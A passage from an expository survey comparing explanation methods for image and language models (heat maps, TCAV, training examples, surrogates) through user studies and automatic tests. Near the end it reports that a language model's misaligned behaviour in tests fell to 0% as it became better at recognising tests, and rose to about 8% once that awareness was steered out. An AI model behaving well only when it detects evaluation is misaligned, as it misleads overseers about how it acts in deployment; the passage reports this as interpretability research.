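is flawed, because it classifies every bird on water as a gull.

For a gull away from water, integrated gradients gives both networks the scores (1.5, 1.5, 0), so someone who looks only at such photographs can't tell the networks apart. For an ordinary brown bird on water, the scores are (0, 0, 1) for the sound network and (0, 0, 5) for the flawed one. Heat maps usually scale their colours to the largest score, so both maps would mark only the water. The sound network would then appear to have the flaw, although water doesn't change its answer.

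Adebayo and colleagues measured how often heat maps raise such alarms. For images with the hospital tag, they compared each heat map with an ideal map that marks only the tag. Their measure of visual similarity is 1 for identical pictures and usually far below 0.1 for two random ones. A useful method would score high for flawed networks and low for sound ones:

| Images | Plain gradient, flawed network | Plain gradient, sound network | Integrated gradients, flawed network | Integrated gradients, sound network |
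|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

For dogs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better when the network did not rely on the tag than when it did. A developer who saw a bright tag in such a map would have learned almost nothing about whether the network was flawed.

Some of these alarms may reflect real but harmless effects. The researchers defined reliance by whether the tag changed the network's answer, but a heat map can also show a small change in the logit, as it does for water in the gull network. The maps are still no more useful for finding flaws, because they don't distinguish harmless effects from serious ones.

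On ordinary images without the tag, the plain gradient and integrated gradients gave rather different maps for flawed and sound networks, with similarities between 0.32 and 0.42. But a developer usually has only one network and can't make this comparison, and a single map can't mark a tag that isn't in the picture. None of the heat-map methods worked reliably for the blurred background, even on images that contained the blur.

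TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them as concepts, but it detected the blur less reliably. When they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, the scores didn't differ significantly between flawed and sound networks. The same would happen with the two gull networks, because both have a TCAV score of 1 for plumage. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that TCAV is less prone to false alarms than heat maps. It can still produce them, since the sound gull network also has a score of 1 for water.

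The ranking of training examples had a similar weakness. Examples with the planted signal rose in the ranking for flawed networks, but a developer had to start from an image that contained the signal and notice what the top examples had in common. The researchers calculated these rankings on a linear surrogate of each network. The surrogate's outputs correlated with the network's at 0.87, so some of the error may come from the surrogate.

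Because the signals were planted, this experiment has a known answer for all three kinds of explanation, while most benchmarks have one for only a single kind. The three still can't be ranked by a single score, because the researchers compared heat maps by visual similarity and the other two with a statistical test for differences between distributions.

They therefore also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier of dog breeds, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The heat maps came from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for many noisy copies of an image. One group of participants had heard about possible misleading signals and the other hadn't. These were the median ratings:

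| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Flawed network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Flawed network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants rejected the flawed network only when they had both the warning and TCAV scores. This may be because TCAV gives each concept its own labelled score, so a person who suspects a tag can check its score.

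Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV still helped a little. They lowered the median rating of the flawed network from 4 to 3, while the sound network's rating stayed at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and an undecided developer might still release the network. Influential examples lowered the rating of both networks equally, so they made people more cautious without helping them find the flaw.

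The results for heat maps agree with those of Zhou and colleagues, who planted watermarks and blurs a year earlier but did not cover TCAV or training examples. Adebayo and colleagues think automatic concept discovery could help with unknown signals, because a method such as ACE might cut out the tag as a separate segment. They don't expect it to find a blur, which has no segment of its own.

### Judging whether an answer is right

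Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared heat maps with training examples on a more practical task. They recruited 320 people online and asked them to decide whether the image network ResNet-34 had labelled photographs correctly. Participants saw each photograph with the network's label and its confidence in that label.

Some also saw a heat map, either from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score as high as possible. Others saw the three training photographs of the predicted class whose activations were closest to those of the input. A further group saw heat maps from a program that marks the most eye-catching object without using the classifier at all. Average accuracy was as follows:

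| Shown in addition to label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown training photographs did significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM heat maps. Heat maps made without the classifier were about as useful as Grad-CAM's, which suggests that participants learned little about the network from Grad-CAM.

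Training photographs helped reveal mistakes when the predicted class looked different from the true one. In one example, the network labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The nearest lorikeets in the training data had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, so the mistake was easy to see. A heat map often just marks the bird, whether the label is right or wrong.

On dogs, people were less accurate when shown the nearest photographs than when shown only the confidence score. The mix of test images explains this result. The network had classified a third of them correctly, a third were ordinary mistakes, and a third contained faint noise designed to cause a mistake. When a dog image contained this noise, the predicted breed often looked almost the same as the true one, and the nearest photographs led people to accept the wrong label.

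Because two thirds of the labels were wrong, someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group achieved on dogs. Nguyen and colleagues also calculated accuracy for ordinary photographs with right and wrong labels in their natural proportions. On dogs, people with training photographs reached 82.9%, slightly more than the 81.1% of a rule that accepts every label above a certain confidence. All the other groups did worse than the rule. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, heat maps improved accuracy by about 2 to 4 points compared with confidence scores alone, and training photographs improved it by a similar amount, about 4 points.

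This task doesn't require understanding the network. A person who doesn't know what a lorikeet looks like can learn it from the training photographs and then judge the label without thinking about the classifier. All participants also saw three random photographs of the predicted class before each question. The group with training photographs therefore saw six examples instead of three, which may have helped regardless of how the researchers chose the extra ones.

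Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine learning researchers. The six shown training photographs were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five shown Grad-CAM heat maps. Training photographs also did better in the main study, but eleven people are too few to confirm the difference. In *HIVE*, also from 2021, neither heat maps nor built-in prototypes let people distinguish right predictions from wrong ones. Training photographs may work better than part-prototypes because they show whole objects, but neither study tested this.

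The researchers also checked whether automatic measures could replace such studies. Three common benchmarks score a heat map by whether it marks the object inside a hand-drawn box. Across the two heat-map methods and two sets of images, these scores correlated with participants' accuracy at only −0.12 to 0.22. People often judged the label correctly even when the heat map missed most of the object.

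### Which explanations people prefer

People can like an explanation without learning anything from it. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had given its answer. LIME had the highest average rating on both tasks, 4.78 for reviews and 5.36 for incomes. The prototype model had the lowest on incomes, 4.20, although prototypes produced the largest overall gain in accuracy on altered inputs. The combination of all four kinds of explanation had high ratings but no clear effect on accuracy.

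They then tested whether students were better at predicting the model's output on altered inputs when they had rated the explanation highly. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for incomes. A weak connection is still possible, but ratings like these can't be used to tell which explanation will help.

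How an explanation looks on the screen can affect preferences too. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 people heat maps, concept scores and prototypes for photographs of birds. The explanations were mock-ups, which let the researchers control their appearance. Each kind came in a fixed version and three interactive ones, which let users hide less important items, point at a part of the bird to see its name or location, or edit the bird and watch the prediction and explanation change.

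The researchers asked participants to rank these four forms of presentation, but not which of the three kinds of explanation they liked best. Participants preferred the version with names and locations to both the fixed version and the one with edits. Sixteen of the 24 found the fixed concept explanations confusing. The study of concept sums by Ramaswamy and colleagues likewise measured a preference for shorter explanations, not for concepts over other kinds of explanation.

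Twelve participants found the edits overwhelming. Each bird had 64 possible versions, and several parts of the explanation could change at once. Yet six people used edits to correct their reading of the concept scores, for instance by changing the colour of one part and watching the bars. Jacovi and colleagues recommend this process, in which people revise their idea of a system when it does something unexpected. A preference survey alone would have counted against the version with edits, even though it helped these six people.

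### The comparisons side by side

The recent studies in this table change the task or replace people with language models, so they don't directly repeat any of the three older experiments.

| Study | Task | Kinds compared | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal, 2020 | Predict a network's answers | LIME, anchors, prototypes, edits leading to the opposite answer | LIME helped on income data and prototypes on altered inputs | Wide confidence intervals, and prototypes explained a separate network |
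| Nguyen and colleagues, 2021 | Judge whether a label is right | Heat maps, nearest training photographs | Photographs helped on ImageNet but hurt on a mixture of ordinary and manipulated dog images | People can succeed without understanding the network |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | Notice a planted flaw | Heat maps, TCAV, influential training examples | People rejected the flawed network only with TCAV and a warning | Different measures for each kind, and images only |
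| Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025 | Find important parts of a bird and rank forms of presentation | Heat maps, concept scores, prototypes | People preferred names and locations on demand to fixed explanations | Mock-ups, 24 people and no ranking of the kinds |
| *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, 2026 | Predict a text classifier's answers | Concepts, LIME, written reasons | Small gains with three of four language models | No human participants, and the language models could solve the task themselves |

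## Why feature attribution is often the first method chosen

None of these experiments found a general advantage for feature attribution, yet researchers use it more than any other kind of explanation, at least for language. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) used a language model to classify about 2,000 papers on explaining language technology. Feature attribution was the most common approach among both specialists in the field and researchers outside it.

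Convenience explains part of this. Calderon and Reichart found that researchers in other fields often choose LIME and SHAP, probably because they already know these methods and the software is well documented, which they call the wrong reason. But there is also an argument from tractability:

1. Feature attribution works on a trained network as it stands.
2. It requires no concept labels, no retraining and no choice of a simpler model.
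3. Its output always has the same form, one number for each part of the input, so researchers can compare methods and state properties that every method should have.
4. Software can score the results without human participants.
5. Researchers should therefore start with feature attribution.

In *CoProNN*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) say a key advantage of heat maps is that they need no adaptation to the task and take "minimal manual effort". Gevaert and colleagues, who compare only attribution methods, say these are popular because heat maps are easy to display. They test these methods automatically because studies with people are hard to set up and usually infeasible for every new application.

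### Trained networks, labels and simpler models

Feature attribution works on almost any trained network. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to two image networks, two text networks and a chemistry network. A part-prototype network, by contrast, needs an architecture that learns the prototypes together with the task, as *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) explains. Someone who already has an accurate network may not want to replace it.

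But leaving the network unchanged is an advantage only over built-in explanations. TCAV, LIME and TREPAN also do this, as does a search for the training photographs nearest to an input. Kim and colleagues list "plug-in readiness" among TCAV's goals. LIME and TREPAN need only the network's outputs, whereas computing a gradient requires access to its weights.

Feature attribution needs no concept labels, so it saves work and can reveal patterns that researchers did not expect. Achtibat and colleagues point out that tests for known concepts lack this exploratory potential.

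Labels are starting to take less work to produce, though. Chiaburu and colleagues asked an entomologist how to tell apart five species of wild bee that people often confuse. Three descriptions were enough, including "fuzzy orange" and "smooth shiny dark brown", and an image generator turned them into example pictures. To explain a new photograph, the software searches these examples and some random images for the ten with the closest activations, and reports a concept if at least four of them show it. The entomologist supplied a few phrases instead of a collection of photographs. However, some of the generated bees look distorted, and the method can't report a feature that the entomologist didn't mention.

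Feature attribution also doesn't require a choice between, say, a tree and a weighted sum, but it does require other choices. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists five, though each method needs only some of them: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, the altered inputs to use, and the rule for passing scores back through the layers. The survey concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Software provides defaults for these choices, so they take no time. But accepting a black baseline is still a choice, and it is harder to notice than choosing 30 pictures to represent "striped".

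### One number for each part of the input

Attribution methods share a fixed form of output, which lets researchers prove things about them. The completeness of integrated gradients, for example, is a theorem that holds for every dataset, whereas an experimental result on one dataset may not hold on another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds that proofs can reveal connections between methods that look different. For instance, one version of DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the layers, approaches integrated gradients as the changes in the input become small. It would be hard to state a property that covers both a prototype, such as a stored photograph, and a surrogate model, such as a decision tree.

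But methods with comparable outputs can disagree. The survey cites an experiment with six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. A user can use axioms to trace such a disagreement to different assumptions, but still has to choose between them.

Good theoretical properties don't guarantee good test results. Gevaert and colleagues found that DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for deep networks, did no better on some datasets than DeepLIFT, which takes less computation. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that methods with two popular properties, completeness and linearity, can fail to beat random guessing.

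### Scoring without people

Automatic tests can require little computation. For example, a deletion test that removes 15% of the pixels of a 100 by 100 image, 50 at a time, takes 30 runs of the network. Retraining tests require far more computation because, as Jethani and colleagues note, each kind of explanation needs newly trained networks.

A test that takes little compute can still be unreliable, as the unfamiliar images in deletion tests showed. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods for neural networks, identifies the basic difficulty as the lack of correct scores to compare with. This makes feature attributions hard to verify, even though they are easy to compute.

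Surrogates are easier to check in one respect, because a program can compare their outputs directly with the network's. Concepts can also be tested automatically. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) uses concept flipping, which switches off the most important concepts and measures the effect on the output, and concept insertion, which adds them back.

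Chiaburu and colleagues compare concept scores with a known description of the class. The bee *Andrena bicolor* is fuzzy orange and shiny brown but not fuzzy yellow, so its description is (1, 0, 1) in the order orange, yellow, brown. An explanation with the scores (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with this description, close to the maximum of 1. But an explanation that describes the bee correctly scores well even if the network recognises the species by the flowers it visits.

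### What each kind requires

The table shows typical requirements for seven methods.

| Method | Extra data | Training | Runs of the network | Human effort | Automatic tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | A baseline | None | 20 to 300 gradients per input | Interpreting each map | Deletion, randomisation, planted features |
| Nearest training examples | The training data | None | One per training example, then one per input | Comparing pictures | Few: mostly trials with people |
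| ProtoPNet | None beyond the class labels | The whole network, in three stages | One per input | Reviewing up to 2,000 prototypes | Purity, stability, changes outside the rectangle |
| TCAV | About 30 pictures per concept, plus random pictures | Typically 500 linear classifiers per concept | One per probe picture and one gradient per picture of the class | Choosing concepts and collecting examples | Significance test, planted concepts |
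| ACE | About 50 photographs of the class | Clustering, then TCAV | About 7,250 segments per class | Naming the concepts | Classification of collages |
| LIME | None | One weighted sum per input | Thousands of altered inputs | Choosing the parts and the neighbourhood | Fidelity on new samples, agreement between runs |
| TREPAN | Example inputs | One decision tree | At least 1,000 inputs for each choice of test | Limiting the tree's size and reading it | Fidelity on held-out inputs |

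Which method takes the least computation depends on how many explanations someone needs. Explaining 10,000 photographs using integrated gradients with 300 steps would require computing three million gradients. After training, ProtoPNet needs only 10,000 runs, one per photograph, and TREPAN's tree covers new inputs without running the network again.

The time people spend reading the results can also change the comparison. For a class with 1,000 photographs, TCAV needs 1,000 gradients, as many as plain gradient maps of the same photographs. It can reuse them for all 500 classifiers because they don't depend on the CAV. The user then reads one score per concept instead of 1,000 maps. Kim and colleagues make a similar point about two cat photographs, where the ears are brighter in one heat map than in the other. Someone who wants to know how much ears matter for "cat" would have to look through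 many such maps and form an overall impression.

### Attribution steps inside the other kinds

Most of the alternatives use feature attribution in some form. ProtoPNet turns a prototype's similarity scores into a heat map that shows where in the image the prototype matches. The weights of a linear LIME surrogate are attribution scores.

TCAV applies the same measure as plain gradient attribution, but to a direction that people have chosen instead of to each pixel. If the layer is the input and the CAV points along a single pixel, TCAV's sensitivity is exactly the plain gradient score for that pixel.

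Other concept methods apply attribution to a hidden layer. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) does this because pixel scores show where a network detected something but not what it detected. Achtibat and colleagues calculate a separate heat map for each concept by following only the part of the score that passes through the concept's channel.

We can do the same for a gull on water, using integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0, 0). The usual scores are (1.5, 1.5, 1), which split into (1.5, 1.5, 0) through h1 and (0, 0, 1) through h2. This split shows that the network processes the two marks together and the water separately, but it still doesn't show that both marks are necessary.

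Understanding gradients and baselines makes other kinds of explanation easier to learn. That is a good reason to teach feature attribution first, but not to use it first on every problem.

The alternatives can also have feature attribution's faults, but only in the steps that use it. ProtoPNet's rectangle can leave out pixels that affected the match, and TCAV can miss a concept where the gradient is zero. But a badly placed rectangle doesn't change ProtoPNet's similarity score or its contribution to the logit, and TREPAN's tree doesn't use attribution.

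### What a score for each part can't express

Some properties don't belong to any one part of the input. Houben and colleagues describe a network that classifies a person as asleep because "eyes are closed". A heat map can mark the eyes, but the same map would fit a network that responds to open eyes. A blur covers the whole picture, and none of the heat-map methods detected it reliably.

Symmetry is even harder to show in a heat map. Suppose a network checks whether the two halves of a face match by computing 1 − (x1 − x2)², where x1 describes the left half and x2 the right. The output is 1 both for a face with x1 = x2 = 1 and for a blank baseline with x1 = x2 = 0. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give scores that add up to the difference between these outputs, which is 0. They also give the halves equal scores because the halves play the same role, so both scores are 0. The heat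 map is blank, even though setting just one half to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Questions about the whole network cause a different problem. Researchers sometimes answer them by averaging the scores for many inputs or sorting the scores into clusters, as *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) describes. But averages can hide how features combine. In the gull network, integrated gradients gives a white head a score of 1.5 in the two possible photographs that also show grey wings, and 0 in the other six. The average is 0.375. A network that computes

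z = 0.75x1 + 0.75x2 + x3 − 1

gives a white head a score of 0.75 in four of the eight photographs, so the average is again 0.375. The averages for wings and water are also the same in both networks.

Grouping the scores by whether the bird has grey wings would reveal the difference, but only someone who already suspects that the wings affect the head's score would think to try it. A decision tree can find the combination. TREPAN's tests could express the gull network's rule as "white head and grey wings", and the other network's as "at least two of white head, grey wings and water".

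### Questions that call for another kind

Feature attribution is a reasonable first method when someone wants to know which parts of a single input contain the evidence for a prediction and has no particular suspicion to test. Sundararajan and colleagues were in this position when they noticed that several atoms had identical scores, which led them to a flaw in their chemistry network. Other questions are better approached with a different method first.

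Concepts are more useful than heat maps for showing what the network recognises in a region. Achtibat and colleagues show three faces for which an age classifier's heat maps all mark the eyes, but the concepts differ: large irises and round eyes for a small child, more visible eye whites and clearer eyebrows for someone aged 25 to 32, and heavy wrinkles for someone over 60. For birds, the heat maps almost always marked the head or upper body, whatever the species.

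TCAV suits a suspicion about a whole class, because the user can name the suspected concept and get a score for it. For example, a doctor could use it to check whether a network relies on the wrong sign when it grades an eye disease. If nobody can name the concept in advance, researchers can look for groups among the activations. Calderon and Reichart cite a study in which researchers interpreted a language model's representations of Facebook posts and identified boredom as a new risk factor for suicidal thoughts.

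People can judge whether a label is right by comparing the input with training examples. This comparison let participants tell that the network had mistaken a bee-eater for a lorikeet. It works less well for classes that look nearly the same.

A global surrogate is a better starting point for someone who needs the rule behind many decisions, provided that the inputs are readable. Houben and colleagues note that this condition often rules out pixels. A table of patients' measurements, like the heart disease data used to test TREPAN, meets the condition.

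Sometimes it is enough to run the network on well-chosen inputs, as Bilodeau and colleagues advise, without using an explanation method. A loan applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would have changed the decision needs the model's output at that income, not an attribution score for income.

Different audiences also need different kinds of explanation. Calderon and Reichart found that 66.5% of the healthcare papers they counted explained individual cases, since doctors and patients want reasons for a particular decision. 75% of the neuroscience papers explained the model as a whole, because researchers in that field want to understand how language works in general.

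### Where researchers on language models begin

In language research, feature attribution's share of the specialists' papers fell from about 45% in 2017 to about 30% by mid-2024, when Calderon and Reichart's count ended. In the last two years of the count, it accounted for 37.4% of the specialists' papers that didn't use large language models, but only 19.4% of those that did. Explanations that a model writes for its own answers accounted for 10.9% of the first group and 30.8% of the second. These figures measure what researchers published, not which method they tried first.

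Long texts are one likely reason for the change, because a reader can't take in a separate score for every word. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) adds that word scores were unstable when researchers paraphrased the text, and depended on how they altered it.

Recent advice is to start with other methods. In late 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by a Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of language models, recommended beginning with the simplest methods. Its examples are prompting, steering, probing (training a simple classifier on the activations) and reading the model's written reasoning; they don't include input feature attribution.

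The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) concerns Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda presents this as a case where simple steering was more effective than complex methods. Attribution scores for the words in a test might have shown which words led the model to recognise it, but not how the model would behave if it didn't recognise the test.

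Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, give attribution a larger role. They consider observing a model's behaviour fundamental. They use linear probes to look for concepts researchers can name, and sparse autoencoders to find others. They then use attribution to measure how much the sparse features active on one prompt contribute to each other and to the output. In Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, a replacement model supplies these features, so the method combines a surrogate, learned concepts and attribution.

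Each analysis also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how the model adds any two numbers. To find the general method, researchers have to compare many related prompts.

How easy a method is to run still matters in this work. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, for example, presents a method that needs only one run of the language model and no replacement model. But ease is no longer a reason to start with feature attribution, because with a language model it is usually easier to change the prompt and read the answer.
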